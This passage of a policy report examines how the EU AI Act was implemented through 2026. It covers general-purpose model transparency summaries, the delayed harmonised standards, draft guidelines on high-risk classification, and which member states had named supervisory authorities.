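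One topic at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, was "marginal-risk clauses" in companies' safety frameworks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until it has strong protections against misuse, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model without them. A marginal-risk clause might let the developer relax its own protections, on the argument that its model would add little to the existing danger. The AI Office told members that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards.

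This matters because a few developers with such clauses could each lower their protections in response to the others. It is also a significant question of interpretation to settle in a closed meeting. Meta had no seat there because it had not signed the code. Rightsholders had no seat either, although the participants also discussed what developers must disclose about their web crawlers. The AI Office expects signatories to publish how their crawlers treat opt-outs and to let affected rightsholders receive automatic notice of changes. The taskforce was still working through this a year after the duties began, which suggests that practice on copyright had not settled.

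### A year of duties without enforcement

Outsiders can check only part of what developers did in the year before the Commission could enforce the duties. Developers have to publish only one of the main documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, the summary of training content. No one seems to have systematically audited their copyright policies or the Model Reports they send to the AI Office, so there is almost no public evidence on either.

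There is somewhat more evidence on safety frameworks, because many companies had published one before the Code existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and organises responsibility for them, and drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had done it.

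According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field. The companies also wrote these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, not to satisfy the AI Act, and the versions that signatories send to the AI Office may contain more detail. Still, one would expect frameworks to remain vague under the Code, since it lets each developer define its own acceptable risk. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI had published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. Such accounts are useful, but they are companies' descriptions of their own work.

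**Public documentation.** Dalerci and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, compared signatories with non-signatories. They turned the Code's Transparency chapter and its documentation form into 21 questions and looked for answers in what 13 providers had published about 39 models. Each answer earned zero, one or two points, for a maximum of 42. Between March and May 2026, the models scored between 18 and 38. Providers usually described a model's architecture and how to access it. They said much less about training data and efforts to reduce bias, and for about 85% of the models they disclosed nothing about the energy used in training.

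Signatories scored only slightly higher than non-signatories. Their lead was mostly in information for users, such as guidance on deployment, rather than in training data or computing resources. Signing the Code was one of the scoring criteria, which may account for part of the lead.

However, a low score does not establish a breach. The study is better evidence of what a buyer could find out than of who obeyed the law, because the Code lets developers keep most of this information for the authorities, and several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, came out before August 2025. The scoring also involved a fair amount of judgement. The results of an automated check initially differed from the human scores on 27% of items, and on 16% after the researchers had revised both the rules and the scores.

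**Smaller developers.** *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports a search for mentions of the Act on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The search covered more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages on which owners describe their uploads. Two people read and classified the matches and found that only 1,394 cards (0.033%) actually mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or two claiming that the model complied or that users were responsible for obeying the law. Few explained how the owner had complied.

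Most repositories probably contain nothing that the model duties cover, so the tiny percentage is less damning than it sounds. The individual cases are more informative. One owner claimed to be outside the rules because the Act applied only above 10^23 operations of training compute, but that figure is an indicative criterion in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, retired them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". The law therefore changed some behaviour before anyone could enforce it, though in this case the owner withdrew models rather than improving their documentation.

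### The missing training-data summaries

The clearest test is the public summary of training content, because a developer either publishes one or does not. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a summary began. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral followed with its 3-series models. All three companies had signed the Code, but by 9 December none had published a meaningful summary for these models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a group that campaigns for open data. OpenAI and Google had described the data only very briefly in the documents accompanying their models.

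Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched more systematically, using search engines, AI search tools and the developers' own websites, repositories and technical reports. By 20 January 2026 they had found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They may have missed some, because the Act does not fix one place for publishing summaries. But Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, so the search is unlikely to have missed summaries from those two.

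The researchers found four summaries from other providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They checked each against up to 242 items, such as whether the provider had filled in a field and whether the answer was clear. Each item earned full, half or no credit, and important items counted for more. The transparency score measures how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information was, and the usefulness score measures how easily readers could find and understand it.

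| Model | Provider | Full signatory of the Code | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | No | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | No | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | Yes | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | No | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Three of the four providers with a proper summary had not signed the Code. The sample is very small, but it suggests that signing was a poor guide to whether a provider would publish one. Bria AI's good score was relatively easy to get because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail. Microsoft's document left out whole sections and answered one question about data with a general assurance that the company follows the law. But Microsoft never called it an AI Act summary, and none was due until August 2027 because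 Phi-4 came out before August 2025.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab, which also produced the January study, assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing when enforcement began. Anthropic, Google and Mistral had all published by then. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them in significantly different ways, which would make it hard for a publisher to find out whether a particular model was trained on its articles. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important differences. *GPAI Training Transparency*, the Lab's online tracker, gives an undated count of 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Some of the missing summaries may be for older models and not due yet.

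The timing suggests that the large developers responded more to the prospect of fines than to the legal duty. They did not publish in the first five months, but did in the seven months before the Commission gained its powers. The AI Office released the template only nine days before the duty began, which partly excuses the delay, but a Swiss research initiative and a volunteer project in Poland had filled it in by January. The large developers probably had more data to describe, and they certainly had more reason to worry about giving copyright holders material for a lawsuit.

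## Why the technical standards for high-risk systems came late

The duties on the CV-screening tool were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. If they had, the firm selling it would have had no harmonised standard to follow, because the Commission did not cite the first one until 14 October. In its amending regulation, the European Union gave the late standards as one of its reasons for postponing the duties.

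The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies and draft in working groups on subjects such as engineering and cybersecurity. They work for companies, trade unions, consumer groups, universities or public authorities.

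### How a harmonised standard is made

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* divides the process into six steps, beginning with a formal request from the Commission. By October 2026 only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, had been through all of them.

| Stage | Usual time | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission requests standards, and CEN and CENELEC accept or refuse | One month to reply | Requested 22 May 2023 and again 23 June 2025 |
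| A working group drafts the text and settles its members' comments | No fixed limit | Draft agreed 14 October 2025 |
| National bodies collect comments and vote in a public enquiry | 12 weeks | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| The working group deals with the comments, and national bodies hold a formal vote | No fixed limit for the comments, about two months for the vote | Approved by 10 July 2026 |
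| CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard | Weeks | Adopted 12 July 2026 |
| The Commission assesses the standard and cites it in the Official Journal | No fixed limit | Cited 14 October 2026 |

During the public enquiry, anyone in a participating country can comment through the national standards body without being a member. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations can also comment on JTC 21's drafts, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. They include Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

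The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how open the process is, that its officials assess finished standards using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests must be reproducible, and compliance must be objectively verifiable. Requirements should also concern the product, not the skills or resources of the company that makes it. These demands are harder to meet in a standard on the fair treatment of job applicants than in one for lifts.

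Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than six months before the Council and Parliament agreed on the Act. It asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC accepted, with a deadline of April 2025. That gave them just under two years, and the enquiry and formal vote alone would take about five months of that time. In September 2024 they told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed.

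The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025, after the first deadline had passed. Articles 1 and 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards and the final report, respectively. The European Parliament's briefing also gives August 2025, but JTC 21's slides for officials from the member states, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), wrongly give August 2026.

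CEN and CENELEC therefore had only ten weeks, an impossible deadline because a single public enquiry takes longer than that and none of the requested standards had yet reached that stage. Officials may have chosen the date much earlier, since the new request came nine months after the warning about delays. Companies could not use the date to predict when they would get the standards.

### The first standard to be finished

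EN 18286 supports Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, would have saved time, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, explains the problem in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. For a firm that sells software for screening applicants, losing a customer is a risk to the organisation, but the Act is concerned with the qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects, even if every customer is happy with it.

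JTC 21's working group agreed unanimously on the draft standard on 14 October 2025, according to the November 2025 edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. The enquiry began on 30 October. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October 2026. The process took 50 weeks from the start of the enquiry to citation, even though the working group had agreed on the draft unanimously.

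EN 18286 covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and Smith says it is intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It helps the software firm organise its compliance work, but the firm still has no cited standard that explains how to test whether its CVs are representative or how much risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its effect. Quality management was probably also one of the easier subjects, because standards bodies have written about it for decades.

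### The other standards

All the other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Danish Standards, which provides JTC 21's secretary, published the most detailed recent account of their progress, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), on 10 July. Luxembourg's official list of AI standards, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), adds several details missing from that account. The December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives the earlier plans. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

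| Draft | Subject | Plan or status in December 2025 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Finish draft by mid-December | In enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness: logging | Start enquiry on 23 January 2026 | In enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness: transparency | Same draft as logging | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness: human oversight | Same draft as logging | In development |
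| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Redraft by Christmas | In enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft by early 2026 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Working draft by early 2026 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Start enquiry by February 2026 | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Consultation on working draft | Enquiry finished; comments being processed |
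| prEN 18288 | Types of computer-vision task | Consultation on working draft | In enquiry until 16 July |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language processing | Consultation on committee draft | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international standard) | In enquiry until 10 February 2026 | In development |

Most of the December plans slipped by several months. If the enquiry on logging ran for the usual 12 weeks, it opened in late May, four months late. JTC 21 also reorganised the trustworthiness framework. In December it had two parts, the second of which was to cover accuracy and robustness. By July it had three, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Luxembourg's list of major projects contained no general standard on accuracy or robustness, though it did include more specialised projects, such as the one on computer vision.

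If the risk-management standard takes 50 weeks from the start of its enquiry, as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it in about April 2027. The standards on bias and datasets would follow in August or September 2027 if their enquiries opened in September 2026 as planned. The software firm would then have about three months to apply them before its duties begin on 2 December. These drafts are more contentious than EN 18286, so they could well take longer. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and officials would presumably have to extend it for any standard not finished by then.

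JTC 21 had planned a technical report to help companies prepare while they waited for the standards. It would outline the standards and explain the main terms and types of requirement. The committee expected to send the report to enquiry in early 2026, but in July it too was still in development.

### Why the drafting took so long

One reason given for the delay is that the subject matter was new. When the Commission revised its request, it described the subjects as "technically complex and novel". JTC 21 told the member states that its standards were the first of their kind. In a commentary on the delay, Smith argued that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art to write down. The committee could take some material from international work, particularly on logging and transparency, but not the core of the risk-management standard. In 2024 it declined to develop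 two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

EU standards for much older technologies have also been late, so the novelty of AI cannot be the whole explanation. Smith cites a revision of the main cement standard that has been under way for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive checks by notified bodies. Given this history, legislators had good reason to expect delays when they set the AI Act's dates.

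The AI standards have to protect people's fundamental rights as well as their health and safety. Product standards had not normally covered rights. The Ombudsman's office said the standards bodies would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones (text reproduced in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

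Suppose a CV-screening tool shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women. An engineer can measure this gap, but whether it is acceptable depends on its cause, on discrimination law and on how much unfairness a society will tolerate to get a useful tool. A committee of technical experts has no special authority to decide how much unfairness is tolerable. The same standards also have to cover credit scoring and medical devices, where a limit that suited recruitment might make no sense.

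The Joint Research Centre accepts that general standards cannot set accuracy thresholds for every system. It wants the standards to specify how a provider chooses its measures and thresholds and what evidence the provider must produce to justify them. This compromise is sensible but hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Inspectors cannot check compliance with a standard that is too general, but one that is too specific will be wrong for many products.

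The Commission found this problem in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. One of their main criticisms was the level of detail in the technical requirements. They also found problems with the standards' scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together. Problems of fit make delays spread. A provider has to choose its data checks and human oversight in light of the risks it has identified, so late changes to the risk-management draft can force changes to other drafts.

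JTC 21 worked for more than a year from a request based on the Commission's proposal, while the legislators were still changing the text. The revised request, which reflected the final Act, came 11 months after the Act's publication. This probably caused some rework, but it seems a weaker explanation for the delay than the others. The Commission kept the same ten subjects in the new request, and experts could already read the final law from July 2024. The Commission made the early request to gain time, and the standards might have come even later if it had waited for the final law.

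One reason for the delay is that a very large committee has to agree on the content of the standards by consensus. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The Joint Research Centre found that participants had often struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover. Disputes continued over the text itself, and in late 2025 the working group on risk management was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft.

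JTC 21 was short of people with the right skills. It told the member states that interest in its work had attracted many experts who were new to drafting standards. ETUC reported from the Copenhagen meeting that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Both accounts can be true, since a committee can have plenty of members and still lack people who can write a reproducible test for bias. In December 2025, eight months after the first deadline, the group working on datasets was still asking for more contributions, and AFNOR, the French standards body, was still collecting ideas for a course to train JTC 21's members.

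Neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC gave figures for how many experts were missing or how long this delayed the work. In explaining the delay, CEN and CENELEC also had an interest in stressing the difficulty of the task, while the Commission had an interest in stressing the committee's shortcomings.

The Commission's own checks also add time. In late 2025 it reviewed the cybersecurity draft and asked for so many improvements that the drafting team began a full rewrite. It also decided to assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, which is why it was still assessing the drafts on bias and datasets in July 2026. These checks may save time overall, because under an earlier system that relied on outside consultants, the Commission often found problems only when a finished standard came up for citation.

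### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC oversee the work of all their committees. On 30 September 2025 they stopped JTC 21 from starting projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. At a meeting on 14–16 October they went further and adopted two exceptional measures, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026:

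- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- If national bodies approved a draft in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

Some members of the working groups were concerned about the decisions, according to ETUC. The objection is that the measures weaken the consensus that gives a standard its authority. A working group normally writes and debates its draft, but here a few people would write it and the rest would comment at the end. A small group also gives more influence to those with the time and money to join it.

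CEN and CENELEC replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that they had a duty to balance speed with inclusiveness and consensus. They described the measures as exceptional and temporary. The working groups would still see every draft, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. JTC 21's chair also prepared a plan to carry out the decisions while taking the experts' concerns into account.

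The reply is reasonable on the drafting group but weaker on the vote. In the same statement, CEN and CENELEC said that if they skipped the formal vote, they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. An equality body could therefore report a serious flaw in the bias standard during the enquiry and still see the flawed text published. The Commission could refuse to cite the text, but that would bring back the delay the measure was meant to avoid.

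The shortcut did not speed up the first standard. According to Danish Standards, EN 18286 went through a formal vote after all, and the draft on evaluating computer vision was also heading for another vote. Only EN 18286 had been published by late October 2026, so it was already too late for several drafts to meet the year-end target for the whole set.

Before these measures, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had argued that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public had a right to know whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it did not hold this information. It cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The survey is some evidence against domination by industry, although a headcount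 doesn't measure who writes the text or wins the arguments.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully. But on 27 November she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Why the Commission did not write common specifications

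The Commission could have considered writing the missing rules itself, as common specifications under Article 41, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any "at this stage". It preferred harmonised standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

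The law was not an obvious obstacle. Article 41 requires that a request for standards has failed, and the missed deadline of 31 August 2025 arguably met that condition. It also requires that no standard is expected within a reasonable time, which was more doubtful because CEN and CENELEC were promising standards by the end of 2026. The Commission did not rely on either point in its answer to the Ombudsman and presented the decision as a matter of policy.

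The Commission also had practical reasons to be cautious about writing the specifications itself. Seven of its officials were registered to follow JTC 21's work, two of them less actively involved. Writing detailed rules on ten subjects would have needed many more. Officials would have faced the same question of how large a gap between male and female applicants is acceptable. Companies might also have had to adapt twice, because harmonised standards would later have replaced the specifications.

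These reasons are less convincing for simpler subjects such as logging. The Joint Research Centre suggested that a logging standard could include a minimum set of items for every system to record, such as timestamps, software versions and users' actions. A short common specification based on that list would have given the software firm something definite to build, though it would not have settled any dispute about fairness.

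The Commission also gave up a way to press JTC 21 when it ruled out common specifications for the time being. For general-purpose models, it had promised binding common rules if the Code of Practice proved inadequate, but JTC 21 members who disliked a compromise could keep arguing without much fear that officials would write the text instead.

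## Missing guidance and national authorities for high-risk systems

Standards help a firm meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but the firm first has to know whether those requirements apply to its product. Market surveillance authorities can penalise a firm that misclassifies a high-risk system, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out. A firm that wrongly treats its system as high-risk pays for risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment that the law doesn't require. Firms also need to know early whether the requirements apply, because building in logging and human oversight during development is much cheaper than adding them later.

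The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026, six months before the Annex III duties were due to begin, to publish guidelines with practical examples on classifying systems as high-risk. The Commission missed that deadline, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that would supervise firms.

### How the classification test works

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the test in Article 6 to providers. The software must first be an AI system, meaning it infers from its input how to produce an output. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by exam mark probably falls outside the Act because it makes no such inference.

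The provider then has to establish the system's intended purpose, which depends on everything the provider publishes about the system, including sales material and technical documentation. A firm can't avoid the rules by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertising shows a recruiter using the product. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. That could cover many chatbots, since anyone can paste CVs into one, so providers will presumably write exclusions into all their material.

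Next, the provider checks the intended purpose against the two annexes. The list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and a listed use stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. Providers of Annex III systems can then claim the exemption in Article 6(3) if the system is intended for one of these tasks:

- A narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a drafted text, without materially changing the outcome.
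- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- Preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A system needs to meet only one of these four conditions to qualify for the exemption, but the European Commission reads them all narrowly and in light of the Act's underlying requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. Profiling, such as predicting someone's performance at work from their personal data, still rules out the exemption. A provider also can't qualify by splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

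### One clear case and one doubtful one

The CV-ranking tool is plainly high-risk, and the software firm had little need for guidelines to work this out. The draft includes an almost identical product, which compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, a "top 5 candidates" list or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can override the results, but they rely on them as a main input.

Suppose the firm also sells software that extracts information from CVs and puts it in a database that recruiters can search. The draft exempts such a system. (It describes the task as "narrow procedural" but cites the legal provision on preparatory tasks, presumably a drafting error.) If a recruiter searches the database for people with five years' experience and a particular technical skill, and the software returns 40 names, it is unclear whether that list is a search result or a shortlist. Another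 example in the draft classifies a tool as high-risk because it searches CV databases using a recruiter's criteria and generates a shortlist. If the software also sorts the names by relevance, it is ranking candidates, and the exemption looks very doubtful.

Other recruitment examples in the draft show how a small change in design can alter the result:

| What the software does | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
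|---|---|---|
| Writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Chooses the necessary qualifications itself | High-risk | Can affect applicants' prospects |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register | Exempt | Only confirms a fact |
| Audits anonymised records of past hiring | Exempt | Examines completed decisions only |
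| Compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns and evaluates the recruiters' characteristics | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Helps candidates adapt their own CVs to a vacancy | Outside Annex III | The candidate controls it, not the employer |

These examples are much more useful to a product manager than the wording of Article 6. They may also surprise firms that had already classified their products. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expected. The law firm also thought the draft applied the test for regulated products broadly enough to cover more of them than businesses may have assumed.

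Even the final guidelines will not be binding. A national authority could disagree with an example, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Fifteen weeks late, and still a draft

The Commission began gathering views on classification early, with a first consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Barnes & Thornburg reports that Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, signalled a delay on 26 January 2026, a week before the deadline.

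The European Commission published the draft on 19 May, fifteen weeks after the deadline. Companies initially had five weeks to comment, until 23 June, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, but the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July. The draft already gave the postponed dates for the high-risk duties, although Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted the postponement. If the Annex III duties had begun on their original date, the consultation would have closed ten days earlier, and firms would have had to comply without a final text. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models also came late, but they were final when the duties for those models began.

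The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. This matters less now that the Annex III duties begin in December 2027, since firms can plan from the draft and have a year to adjust to any changes. But a firm unsure whether its product counts as high-risk still has to decide whether to build it as a high-risk system before the guidelines are final.

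### The other guidance

Classification was one of twelve subjects on which the Commission announced guidance in November 2025. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the postponement, lists all twelve. The table shows the subjects and how far the work had progressed on the dates stated.

| Subject | A question it should help answer | Progress |
|---|---|---|
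| High-risk classification | Do the duties apply to this CV tool? | Draft published 19 May 2026 |
| Transparency duties | When must people know that they are dealing with AI? | Draft published 8 May 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | How should the firm assess its data and risks? | Still to come in May 2026 |
| Duties of providers and deployers | What must the firm do, and what must the bank do? | Still to come in May 2026 |
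| Responsibilities along the value chain | When does a bank that adapts the tool become its provider? | In preparation in May 2026 |
| Substantial modification | Which updates require a new conformity assessment? | Announced November 2025 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, with a template | What should a public employer assess before using the tool? | Announced November 2025 |
| Overlap with other EU law | Can one set of documents serve two laws? | Announced November 2025 |
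| Serious incidents | When and how must the firm report harm? | Draft published 26 September 2025 |
| Monitoring after sale | What information should the firm collect from customers? | Announced November 2025 |
| Quality management in smaller companies | Which procedures can a small firm simplify? | Announced November 2025 |
| Designation of conformity assessors | What must an assessor be competent to do? | Announced November 2025 |

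NSF (2026), a standards and certification organisation, reported that both May drafts had been published. The transparency guidelines are probably the furthest along, since NewsNow's *AI Act News*, a headline aggregator, listed a law firm's article about the "final" version that summer.

For the firm with the CV-ranking tool, the guidelines on requirements matter far more than those on classification, because it already knows that its tool is high-risk but not how an inspector will judge whether its data are representative. Most of the standards are unfinished, so Commission guidance would be the most obvious substitute.

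The overlap with data-protection law also causes a practical problem. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the firm needs to know which applicants are disabled, but EU law restricts the use of such information. The Commission planned joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities. It also planned guidelines on the overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, and with the EU's rules on machinery. Without such guidelines, a manufacturer of an AI-controlled machine could end up preparing similar risk assessments under several laws.

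The guidelines on value-chain responsibilities cover companies that may not expect to be providers. Under Article 25, a bank that puts its own name on the CV tool can take on the provider's duties, as can a company that turns a general office assistant into a recruitment tool. Until the Commission explains when these duties apply, such companies will have to rely on the text of the article and legal advice.

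### Which countries had named their authorities

Member states had to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 2 August 2025. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of their preparations. The European Commission warned that it could start infringement proceedings, the EU's legal action against member states, if a country failed to name a market surveillance authority. Later counts show slow progress:

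- In March 2026, the Commission listed single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries, as Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, reported. The single point of contact is the market surveillance authority that represents a country in dealings with the Commission and other member states.
- On 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. Twelve had named one or had announced or proposed their choices, and six had designated none.

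Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Italy was among the nine with a complete set of authorities. An EU average would therefore overstate how much of the market had one. The six countries with no authorities were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* concluded, by contrast, that all member states had complied. The law firm appears to have counted existing bodies that check many kinds of products, whereas the Future of Life Institute looked for designations under the AI Act. The Institute's count is probably the better guide for the CV tool, because a body that inspects lifts or toys has no obvious responsibility for recruitment software.

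Ireland finished early by giving the work to existing bodies. It named 15 of them in September 2025, and the government described the country as one of the few that were fully ready, according to *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025). A regulator that already supervises banks or medicines knows those industries, but each of the 15 bodies also needs access to people who understand AI. Ireland planned to set up a national AI office by August 2026 to coordinate the bodies. Cyprus avoided the coordination problem by giving all the main roles to its communications commissioner.

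Germany chose its telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, for both roles. The cabinet approved the necessary bill on 10 February 2026, six months after the deadline, and in June both chambers of parliament still had to deal with it. Spain created a specialised AI supervision agency in 2023, before the EU had agreed on the Act, but in June 2026 its choice of notifying authority, the body that approves assessors, still depended on a draft law.

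Member states did much better at naming the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data-protection authorities, and all 27 had done so by June 2026. The Act lets these bodies request documents about Annex III systems when they need them for their existing work. Naming them was probably easier because governments mainly had to list bodies that already existed, whereas a market surveillance authority needs powers to inspect AI systems and impose fines.

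A designated authority may still lack the staff and expertise to do its job. Article 70 requires countries to give their authorities adequate money, technical resources and staff, but there appear to be no EU-wide figures on how many people they have assigned to the Act. As a rough guide to the scale, the Commission's proposal estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff to supervise some AI systems centrally and run an EU programme for testing AI under supervision. National authorities remain responsible for most other high-risk systems, and smaller countries could struggle to find even a fraction of that number.

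Differences in capacity between national authorities could lead to uneven enforcement, a risk that Marcelin also notes. A well-staffed authority might test the CV tool for bias, while one with fewer staff might only check that the firm has filled in its documents. The draft guidelines advise firms that are unsure about classification to contact their market surveillance authority or the Commission's help desk, but firms in a country with no authority can contact only the help desk.

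### Who needs an outside assessor

The firm with the CV tool assesses its own product, so it does not need anyone else's approval before selling it. The same is true of firms that sell software for scoring borrowers or marking exams.

Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system, such as software that identifies people in a crowd from their faces, can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so a country's failure to name that authority can delay these systems too.

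The assessors that already check medical devices and other Annex I products must also be competent to judge the AI in them. The EU can therefore use existing organisations for this work, but some that know how to test products such as heart monitors may know little about training data.

A country can't designate assessors, called notified bodies, until it has named a notifying authority to approve them. In November 2025, the European Commission reported delays in designating both the authorities and the notified bodies. The Commission was still preparing guidance on the designation procedure, although that part of the Act had applied since August.

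There appears to be no published total of notified bodies designated under the Act, so we can't tell how many biometric systems they could handle. In the same document, the Commission proposed letting an organisation that seeks approval under both the AI Act and a product law submit a single application and go through a single assessment.

### Which gaps would have stopped a firm from complying

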